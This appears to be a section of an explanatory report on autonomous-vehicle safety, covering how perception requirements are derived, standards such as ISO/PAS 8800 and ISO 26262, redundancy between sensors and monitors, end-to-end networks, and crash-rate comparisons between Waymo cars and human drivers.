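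Published examples often borrow their thresholds. SMIRK's requirements call for 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres and allow the network to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Its developers took the 93 per cent figure from an example in AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning, and then checked in simulation that it worked for their system. Using a borrowed figure is reasonable for a demonstration, but it does not show that 93 per cent accuracy would be safe on a road.

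In June 2026, ISO's working group on AI safety began two technical reports, which the German standards body, DIN, lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). ISO is also turning the specification into a series of international standards. The first, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), will define the terms and was added to the work programme on 7 October. ISO intends the second part to set general requirements, which later parts can refine for machine learning.

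Some developers are already considering components that ISO/PAS 8800 barely covers. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined the use of large language models in vehicles and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model's behaviour match what people want from it.

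### From stopping distance to missed frames

A worked example shows how a team could derive a threshold and why ISO would struggle to set one for every car. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The system needs half a second to confirm a detection and apply the brakes, which then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second.

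stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 metres

If the team requires the network to work from 30 metres, the car has about 9 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.67 seconds. At ten frames a second, that is enough time for six full frame intervals. The car may cross the 30-metre line just after the camera has taken a picture, so the first useful frame may come a full interval later. Even then, the network can miss five frames in a row and still find the pedestrian in time on the sixth. The requirement then reads, "From 30 metres, the network shall not miss a pedestrian in the car's path in more than five consecutive frames."

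The permitted number of misses changes sharply with speed and road conditions. On the wet road in the table, the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Consecutive misses allowed from 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, dry | 9 m | 24 |
| 40 km/h, dry | 14 m | 13 |
| 50 km/h, dry | 21 m | 5 |
| 60 km/h, dry | 28 m | 0 |
| 50 km/h, wet | 31 m | None, because the car cannot stop in time |

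A universal limit of five misses would be needlessly strict at 30 kilometres per hour and dangerous at 60. This is a good reason to let developers set the limit, provided they have to show their calculation.

In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues carried out a fuller version of this exercise with the car-parts maker DENSO. They considered a car braking from 40 kilometres per hour behind a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and the car stops braking. In the worst case, a further 0.48 seconds, or five frames, without braking makes a collision unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later reused both figures for a camera detector, although the original work was on lidar. A team can reuse the limit for a different detector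 as long as the speed, brakes, frame rate and tracker stay the same, because the limit does not depend on how the detector works.

### What the requirement leaves out

The requirement for the car approaching at 50 kilometres per hour assumes that the pedestrian is visible from 30 metres. If she steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car would hit her at about 32 kilometres per hour even with a perfect detector. The car could stop in time if it were travelling at 41 kilometres per hour or less. The planner therefore needs a requirement governing the car's speed beside parked vehicles.

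The requirement is also limited to people already in the car's path. The car takes about 2.5 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers nearly 4 metres in that time. The network therefore has to detect people on the pavement as well, and the prediction software has to identify which of them will step into the road.

The word "pedestrian" raises the original problem again. A team that tests only with upright adults could report that its network never missed more than five frames, without having tested it on a crouching child or someone who had fallen. SMIRK's developers openly limited their requirement to upright poses, which makes it testable but excludes a person lying in the road.

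A network's average detection rate does not show whether its errors persist from frame to frame. Suppose a network detects pedestrians in 95 per cent of frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing a pedestrian in six consecutive frames would be 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million. But the network could have about the same detection rate if it missed 1 pedestrian in 100 in every frame, perhaps because of reflective strips, and the rest in 4 per cent of frames. The car would then fail to stop for 1 pedestrian in 100. Hawkins's requirement for stop signs has the same weakness if the developer averages it over all signs, since a detector could miss one sign in 20 in every frame and still pass.

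The risk estimate in the work with DENSO depends heavily on this assumption. On frames from a public dataset recorded in a German city, the lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead about 5 per cent of the time. After allowing for sampling error and for crowded scenes, the researchers calculated that 14 or more misses would occur in at most about 1 approach in 10,000. They assumed a stopped vehicle at every junction and junctions 500 metres apart, so this rate allows one dangerous series of misses every 5,000 kilometres. They meant this as a pessimistic limit, and counted every such series as a crash. But the calculation treats misses as independent, and the researchers warn that errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface would recur in every frame. If the vehicle ahead had such a surface, the true risk could be above their limit.

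A better requirement limits runs of misses directly. SMIRK's developers required that, in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. The requirement still exempts 1 per cent of sequences, which could all involve the same kind of person. To prevent that, a team has to set separate limits for children, wheelchair users, people in reflective clothing and any other group it can think of. The list will never be complete, and each group on it needs its own test images.

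### Writing requirements in practice

Companies also have to keep these requirements up to date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 academic or institute researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. The practitioners' employers included Volvo, Scania, Aptiv and Cruise. Two people independently coded the transcripts, and the analysis grouped more than 800 passages into themes.

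Saeeda and Abraham conclude that teams change networks faster than they update the documents describing them. When a team retrains a model or adds an ability, such as predicting where a cyclist will go, the written accuracy limits still describe the old version. They call this mismatch "semantic drift". New sensors cause similar problems, because a camera with a different range or field of view can invalidate requirements in several other parts of the system. A backlog of tests then builds up because teams release software faster than they can recheck it. One engineering manager said the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP used to be the only target, but individual countries now adjust the tests, so a company may need several versions of a requirement.

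The interviews identify problems but do not measure how common they are. Saeeda and Abraham chose participants for their expertise, mostly from Sweden's car industry, and asked them specifically about changing requirements, so it is unsurprising that change dominated the answers. The account still fits the worked example, in which a new camera, frame rate or tracker would make the limit of five missed frames wrong.

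Two of the interviewees described different ways of judging performance. A solution architect at Volvo said that the team calculates accuracy in every scenario and "you take the worst scenario". A machine-learning engineer at Cruise said that a loss in performance must be "justified by an improvement somewhere else" that may matter more. Under the Cruise engineer's rule, a company could release a network that detects more pedestrians overall but fewer wheelchair users. The Volvo architect's rule would prevent that release if the team had made wheelchair users a separate scenario.

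## Independence between sensors, monitors and networks

Better data and tighter requirements reduce the number of people a detector misses, but not to zero. When engineers can't make a part reliable enough, they usually add a second one that does the same job but fails for different reasons. For decades, cars have had two separate hydraulic brake circuits, each serving some of the wheels, so a leak in one leaves the other working. In a self-driving car, the second part may be another kind of sensor, another network, or a monitor that checks the planner's path before the car follows it.

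### Two detectors with a shared weakness

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If instead 5 per cent of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both at once, these shared misses alone occur once in 20,000 objects, 50 times the rate under independence.

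joint miss rate = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

The car now misses about 5 objects in 100,000, about fifty times as many. Almost all of these misses come from the shared cause, so halving every other kind of miss would lower the joint rate by only about 1 per cent.

Weather is the most obvious shared cause, since thick fog or smoke can hide a pedestrian from cameras and lidar together. Others arise during development. If both networks learned from recordings made by the same cars, any scene missing from those recordings is missing for both. Label errors can be worse, because a team may label each scene once and use the same boxes for both sensors. If the labeller overlooked a person in dark clothing, training discourages both networks from detecting similar people, and testing won't record the miss if the test set has the same omission.

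With accurate labels, a team can measure how often the detectors miss the same object. Among 100,000 labelled objects, independent detectors with these miss rates would probably have no joint misses, while detectors with the 5 per cent shared cause would have about five.

Braking whenever either detector reports something also adds their phantom objects together. With three detectors the car can follow the majority, which suppresses one detector's phantoms as well as its misses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed this arrangement at Mobileye, a maker of camera-based driver assistance. They wanted dangerous perception errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. Checking that directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, which they compared to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They proposed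 instead to build three subsystems independently, each on a different technology, and to describe the dependence between any two with a number c:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

For independent errors, c is 1. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour of a dangerous miss, and the same for a dangerous phantom, the majority errs with a probability of at most 6cp², because there are three possible pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. With c at 1 and p at 1 in 100,000, the limit is 0.6 in a billion, so a company could test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of driving.

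Even a small share of errors with a common cause removes most of this saving. In the example of the camera and lidar detectors, c is about 50, and it grows as the detectors improve. If 5 per cent of errors still share a cause when p is 1 in 100,000, c is about 5,000 and the formula allows 3 errors in a million hours, which is 3,000 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend their assumption by reasoning about sensors, without measurements. They argue that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes lidar report phantom objects from particles in the air, so the two seldom make the same mistake, and the phantom objects would cause the car to slow down. This is plausible for light fog but less so for smoke dense enough to block the laser, and it does not address the case where two networks learned the same mistake from the same labels.

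A vehicle with three kinds of sensor may still rely on a single network to detect objects. In the design that Waymo described in December 2025, one learned encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs the objects it detects. Combining the data early lets the network use weak evidence, such as a faint outline in the image together with a few lidar points. But a mistake in the encoder's training can affect how it handles data from all three sensors. Good lidar readings also don't help if the software discards them, as Cummings believed it did in the Cruise bus crash.

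### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

ISO 26262 allows a procedure called ASIL decomposition. If two independent parts can each meet a safety requirement alone, the company may develop them to lower levels than the requirement's own. The two levels must add up to the original if QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4.

| Level of the requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
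| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

Two ASIL B parts can be much cheaper to develop than one ASIL D part. Some requirements stay at ASIL D, including the numerical limit on random hardware failures and the testing of the assembled system. Engineers must also look for dependent failures, such as a shared power supply failing and disabling both parts, or a failure in one part spreading to the other.

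ASIL decomposition offers less assurance for perception than it seems to, because an ASIL does not limit how many pedestrians a network may miss. Running two copies of one network on separate chips protects against hardware faults such as a cracked solder joint, but both copies return the same wrong answer for the same image. Even two different networks, each developed to ASIL B, could both miss a person wearing reflective strips without a fault in either.

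ISO 21448 has no equivalent arithmetic for functional insufficiencies, so a careful team would have to extend its search for dependent failures to the training data and labels. For the network that wrongly judged a car to be on a motorway, Abbaspour and colleagues similarly recommend requiring "diverse sensing procedures" to confirm the location. Satellite positioning and a map, for instance, would probably identify the road correctly even if it looked like a motorway.

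### A monitor that can overrule the planner

The D + QM split suits a learned planner. The company puts the whole ASIL D requirement on a small monitor and develops the planner under ordinary quality control. The planner proposes a path, the monitor tests it against a few fixed rules, and if the path fails, the monitor substitutes a prepared response such as braking in lane. The monitor only has to recognise a dangerous path and respond safely, so it can be a short program that engineers review line by line. The prepared response needs as much thought as the test, because an emergency stop in the middle of a junction, like the one Cruise's reflexive planner made, can itself cause a crash.

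The best-known set of rules for such a monitor is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived from the legal duty to take reasonable care. They started from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way even when you have priority, if the other driver has not.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

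They turned the first rule into a minimum following distance that lets the rear car stop in time even if the front car brakes hard and the rear car speeds up until it responds.

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead | To be calculated |
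| v_r | Speed of the following (rear) car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| a_accel | Greatest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking that the following car applies afterwards | 5 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking expected of the car in front | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the following car covers 10 metres at its present speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 metres per second and needs 44.1 metres to stop. The car in front needs 25 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

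If the gap falls below d_min, the following car must start braking at b_min or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the car in front brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and d_min is defined so that the following car still has room to respond and stop at that moment. In traffic, the monitor calculates a limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restated this rule for following cars, and another for cars approaching head-on, as formal models with safety theorems for both.

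The proof's usefulness depends on the chosen values. Raising b_max to 10 increases the example's gap to 34 metres. With no limit on b_max, the gap is 54 metres, as if every car ahead were already standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. The same applies to the reasonable maximum speed that RSS assumes for people hidden behind parked vehicles. Whoever chose that speed would largely decide how fast a robotaxi could pass a row of stopped cars outside a school.

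RSS also assumes that perception has reported the other vehicles correctly. If perception misses a stopped lorry, the monitor has no gap to calculate and approves the path. If perception reports the lorry but estimates its speed as 20 metres per second, the monitor requires a gap of 29 metres when the car needs 54. In one of the paper's examples of a position error, a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres, about 3 per cent of the distance, could place that vehicle at the roadside when it is in the car's lane. The monitor would then allow the car to continue at full speed when it should already be braking.

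A monitor can catch a missed object only if it has its own source of information. It could use a simple lidar or radar check for any solid obstacle, the kind of component that Salay and Czarnecki thought engineers could program by hand. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had a separate emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off. A second detector may still fail for the same reasons as the first, and its false detections can make the car brake unnecessarily.

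### End-to-end networks

In a system with separate stages, engineers can check the information that passes between them, for example by comparing the list of objects with lidar measurements or a predicted path with the laws of motion. An end-to-end network may have no such list. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, distinguish two designs. A monolithic network turns sensor data into commands in a single model. A modular end-to-end network keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate parts with explicit interfaces, but developers train the parts together, using errors in the final path to adjust the weights in all of them. A monitor can read the interfaces of the modular design. Developers can also train a monolithic network to list objects as an extra output, but its path need not depend on that list.

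Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in 2025 for removing the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he called the boundary between them "ill-defined" and wrote that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify. Teslarati reports that he gave the example of judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put. Waymo stopped using hand-picked descriptions of objects for a similar reason.

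Tesla built tools for inspecting the network to make up for the lost checks, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D within milliseconds and a learned simulator for testing. These tools help engineers find mistakes, but a reconstruction does not by itself stop a car from following a bad path.

Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, also uses a single network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that attempts to combine a rule-based system with a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. He agreed that more data alone will not remove a network's errors and said the architecture has to be safe by design. He also thought it naive to expect engineers to trace a complex machine's behaviour to a single line of code.

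Even so, some checks remain outside Wayve's network. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package for carmakers that combines the network with a chip and active safety systems, a category that normally includes emergency braking. According to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, the first consumer cars with Wayve's software will arrive in 2027 with hands-off driver assistance, which a driver still supervises. Wayve's planned robotaxis will need another safeguard to replace the driver once no one is supervising them.

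According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the chipmaker NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network alongside a "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. TechInformed's *CES 2026* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an evaluator returns control to the simpler classical stack when the evaluator lacks confidence. This helps only if confidence falls when the network is wrong, but networks often make errors with high confidence in unfamiliar scenes.

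RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) adds that the car usually follows the network's path and that both systems run on one chip. A failure of that chip could disable both, unless other hardware can take over. The CLA's driver remains responsible, so we cannot tell from the car's record whether the two systems could manage without a driver.

Waymo rejects what it calls pure end-to-end driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said such systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale of its service (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo had tried the idea in a research model called EMMA, which predicted paths, objects and road layout directly from camera images. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's researchers found that EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot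 of computing power.

Waymo's current design shares much with modular designs. The company trains the parts together but keeps objects and road features as explicit outputs, partly so that software can check them while the car drives. Waymo describes the separate layer that checks each path as independent and "non-negotiable" for driverless operation.

This layer uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and methods inspired by generative AI, so it is not the small, readable monitor of the D + QM split. Its independence is also uncertain, because Waymo says the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, its check would omit any pedestrian missing from them. Waymo does not say in either account whether the layer also reads the sensors directly.

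A similar doubt applies to testing. Waymo's driving software, its automated critic and its simulator all derive from the same foundation model, a large general model that Waymo adapts to each task. Waymo warns that without a rigorous critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework", but if the shared model represents a scene badly, the software could make an error on the road that the critic also misses. Waymo's human reviewers and crash records provide evidence from outside the model, so testing does not depend on it entirely.

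Kou and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in a modular end-to-end system for Level 3 motorway driving. They used systems-theoretic process analysis, which treats a system as a control loop and asks how each action could be missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Analysts normally apply it to a system in operation. Kou and colleagues extended it to data collection, training and verification, and published 14 representative unsafe actions. Several of them concern independence:

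- At high speed, the software may fail to resolve a conflict between sensors, perhaps because it always gives priority to the same one.
- Training may reward fast cruising over safe merging, and because the parts train together, the wrong priority can affect them all.
- The validator that checks paths before release may miss conflicts in dense traffic because its own scenarios don't include them.

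If the training data came from the same scenarios, the validator and the network would share a blind spot. Kou and colleagues propose three monitors that run while the car is driving, covering the car's own motion, the quality of perception and the planned path. When a monitor detects a risk, the system asks the driver to take over, reduces its performance, activates further functions or switches off. Asking the driver to take over is no use in a driverless taxi. The list of hazards comes from expert reasoning, so it shows where to look but not how often each problem occurs. Kou and colleagues report no tests of the monitors.

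### Cameras alone

The dispute over camera-only sensing is separate from the one over end-to-end networks, although Tesla's choices put the company at the centre of both. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve trains its network on many combinations of sensors and expects cameras alone to make sense in some cars and a mixture of sensors in others.

Cameras are cheap, have high resolution and capture colour and texture, so they can read signs and show which way a pedestrian is looking. People also drive mainly by sight. The low cost of cameras lets a company put the same sensors in every car it sells and learn from the data they collect. According to Teslarati, Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Using one kind of sensor also avoids conflicts between different kinds.

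More kinds of sensor do not guarantee a better result. The Subaru that did best in the IIHS night tests uses only cameras to monitor the road ahead, while the Honda and the Mazda that repeatedly hit the dummy combine a camera with radar.

The case against relying on cameras alone is mostly that a single cause can impair all of them at once. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's planned Cybercab as having eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar. Eight cameras offer some protection against a cracked lens, but darkness or fog affects all of them. Cameras also have to infer distance from a flat image, whereas lidar and radar measure it. Thirumalai told Axios that in Waymo's training experiments visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed, and that better AI cannot make up for something the sensors did not capture. A slide in Missy Cummings's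 *Are We There Yet?* calls vision-only self-driving "a non-starter".

Waymo's evidence is hard to weigh because neither the interview nor the accompanying blog post gives figures. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also favour Waymo. Removing lidar from a system designed around it may also make cameras look worse than they would in a system designed for cameras. Tesla, which has sold millions of cars without lidar, has an equally strong interest in the opposite conclusion.

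The argument from shared causes means that a camera-only driverless car has to achieve with one kind of sensor what its rivals can share among three, though it does not prove that cameras are insufficient. If the target is 1 missed object in a million, two independent detectors can reach it by missing 1 in 1,000 each, but a camera-only car needs a camera system that misses only 1 in a million. The company can make the task easier by keeping the car out of fog and heavy rain, but the service then stops in bad weather. With driver assistance, an attentive driver provides the second check. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin began in June 2025 with human safety monitors on board, but early in 2026 Elluswamy said that the service was running without a safety driver.

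## Statistical confidence from road driving

Neither side in the argument over cameras and lidar can show by reasoning alone how often its cars will crash. Driving the cars should eventually reveal their crash rate, and a company whose cars rarely hurt anyone might fairly ask why it should also have to follow ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 8800. The answer depends partly on how many miles the record covers and partly on whether a record for the whole car can be used to judge the networks inside it.

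### Miles needed without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that a fleet drives m miles without a death is then:

P(no deaths in m miles) = e^(−λm)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below λ, a company needs a record so clean that a fleet with a rate of λ would match it no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the mileage:

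m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

NHTSA estimates that there were 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, 3/λ is about 294 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND. Using the fatality rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that 275 million miles of driving would be needed, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Two papers from 1993 had already made the same argument about safety-critical software in general. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered programs that must fail less than once in a billion hours, which would take a single copy more than 100,000 years to run. Littlewood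 and Strigini showed that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we can give it only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

Test driving cannot show before launch that a car will cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the developers would replace the software many times before the test fleet had covered the distance needed. Safety drivers also remove some of the evidence, because once they take over, nobody can tell whether the car would have crashed. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but the result depends on their model of how everyone else would have reacted.

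Small fleets have the same difficulty after launch. If each of the 105 robotaxis that Zoox recalled in July 2026 drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need 56 years to cover 294 million miles.

### Deaths in crashes with Waymo cars

Waymo is the only American company with enough driverless miles to attempt the calculation. It reports more than 270 million through the end of June 2026, and earlier in the year it reported driving over 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). By early December the total was probably around 360 million, more than 294 million.

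But the formula assumes a record with no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that a motorcyclist died in Tempe in 2025 after he hit the back of a Waymo car and another car then hit his motorcycle. A former Waymo adviser wrote that Waymo was apparently not at fault, but the national death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Each death raises the mileage a company needs for the same 95 per cent confidence.

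| Deaths in the record | Number that replaces 3 in the formula | Miles needed at 1.02 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 617 million |

On this measure Waymo has not yet driven far enough, but the national rate is a poor comparison. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts a death once even if three vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. The crash data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study of driverless cars, provide a better figure. In the study's four metropolitan areas, human drivers off the freeways were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3/λ falls to 136 million miles, and a fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 285 million. Waymo's mileage would then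 be enough if its cars had been in no more than two fatal crashes.

### The IIHS study of July 2026

Injuries and minor vehicle damage are far more common than deaths, so researchers can learn about them from fewer miles. At the rate Teoh and colleagues measured for human drivers, 3/λ is only 2 million miles for crashes with injuries.

Crash rates are hard to compare because companies and human drivers report different things. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

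Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, incidents that were not really crashes, and two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. This left 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

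The comparison group was every driver in a police-reported crash in the same metropolitan areas and years, again excluding freeways. Those drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. A ratio below 1 in the table means Waymo's rate was lower.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
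| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With injuries | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the pedestrian and cyclist figures are based on so few crashes that Waymo could have been much better or much worse than human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence about deaths.

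Sorting the incidents took judgement and relied on the companies' descriptions. As a check, Teoh and colleagues searched the reports for signs of police involvement. They found such signs in 68 per cent of the incidents they had marked as reportable, 42 per cent of those marked as possibly reportable and 16 per cent of the rest, which is at least consistent with their sorting.

Location is harder to correct for. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes an automated service in San Francisco that tested in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch it moved to busier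 streets, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was over 30 per cent above that average. If Waymo's cars spent most of their time on such streets, the IIHS study understates their advantage in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, but the same effect could as easily make a company that kept to quiet suburbs look safer than it is.

The injury figures also reflect factors other than how well the software drives. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which is a real benefit because fewer people were there to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human average does not make a car "safe", since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

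### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's figures cover more than five times as many miles, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. The larger sample also allows clearer estimates for people outside the car. According to Waymo, there were 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected with human drivers, and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. There were 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with about 65 expected.

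Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported human crashes to the police figures. Teoh and colleagues call this reasonable but note that it assumes the unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that driverless companies report. Using a method that did not need this assumption, they found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's result. The agreement is reassuring about the methods, but both studies depend on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and they share some of the same miles.

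Quartz (2026) reports a 94 per cent reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries through March, but also analysts' objection that the cars drove only on pre-mapped urban roads. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that the answer was still unknown. He was right to be cautious about deaths, and about companies that publish less than Waymo. But the IIHS study has since made his position hard to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

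### Cummings's crash rates

Missy Cummings reached a much less favourable conclusion from earlier data. In *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, Cummings and Bauchwitz studied more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California between December 2021 and November 2023. The table's second column gives each company's crash rate from the study, as reported in Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). The last column multiplies that rate by the share of the company's incidents that Teoh and colleagues thought a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

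| Drivers | Non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Share likely to be reported | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 224 | Not applicable | 224 |
| Rideshare (such as Uber and Lyft) | Nearly 1,400 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo | About 1,000 | 18% | About 180 |
| Cruise | Up to 3,000 | 35% | Up to about 1,100 |
| Zoox | Up to 4,000 | 19% | Up to about 750 |

Cummings told Land Line that Waymo's cars were "at best" as safe as rideshare drivers, who she said were four to six times more dangerous than the average driver. Waymo generally responds that such comparisons mix trivial contacts with real crashes. According to an earlier edition of Waymo's safety data, 45 per cent of its reported crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Scanlon and colleagues add that a fair human crash rate has to come from the same streets, and all three companies drove mostly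 in dense cities.

The adjustment is rough because the two studies cover different years and places, but it moves Waymo from more than four times the average driver's crash rate to slightly below it. Differences in reporting could therefore account for the whole gap. They may also explain why rideshare drivers appear to crash six times as often as everyone else, since a rideshare company has reasons to record small collisions that a private driver would ignore. Cummings's concern seems better founded for Cruise and Zoox, which remain well above the human rate after the adjustment. Land Line notes that the differences were not statistically significant and that Cummings herself focused on what caused the crashes rather than on the rates.

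### Who causes rear-end collisions

Another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind in nearly half of the crashes that Cummings and Bauchwitz studied, about twice the share for human drivers. Companies tend to blame inattentive drivers, but Cummings argues that the cars often braked for no apparent reason. Land Line reports that in about half of the crashes the car detected something that was not there, and in 10 per cent it failed to detect an object.

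A high share of crashes in which another vehicle hits a driverless car from behind does not by itself show that driverless cars make these collisions more likely, because a car that never hit anything would only have crashes in which somebody hit it. The rate per mile is more informative. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human drivers' cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Minor bumps also account for part of the high share. Among the driverless crashes serious enough for a police report, front-to-rear collisions, whether the driverless car struck or was struck, made up 30 per cent of Waymo's and 17 per cent of Cruise's.

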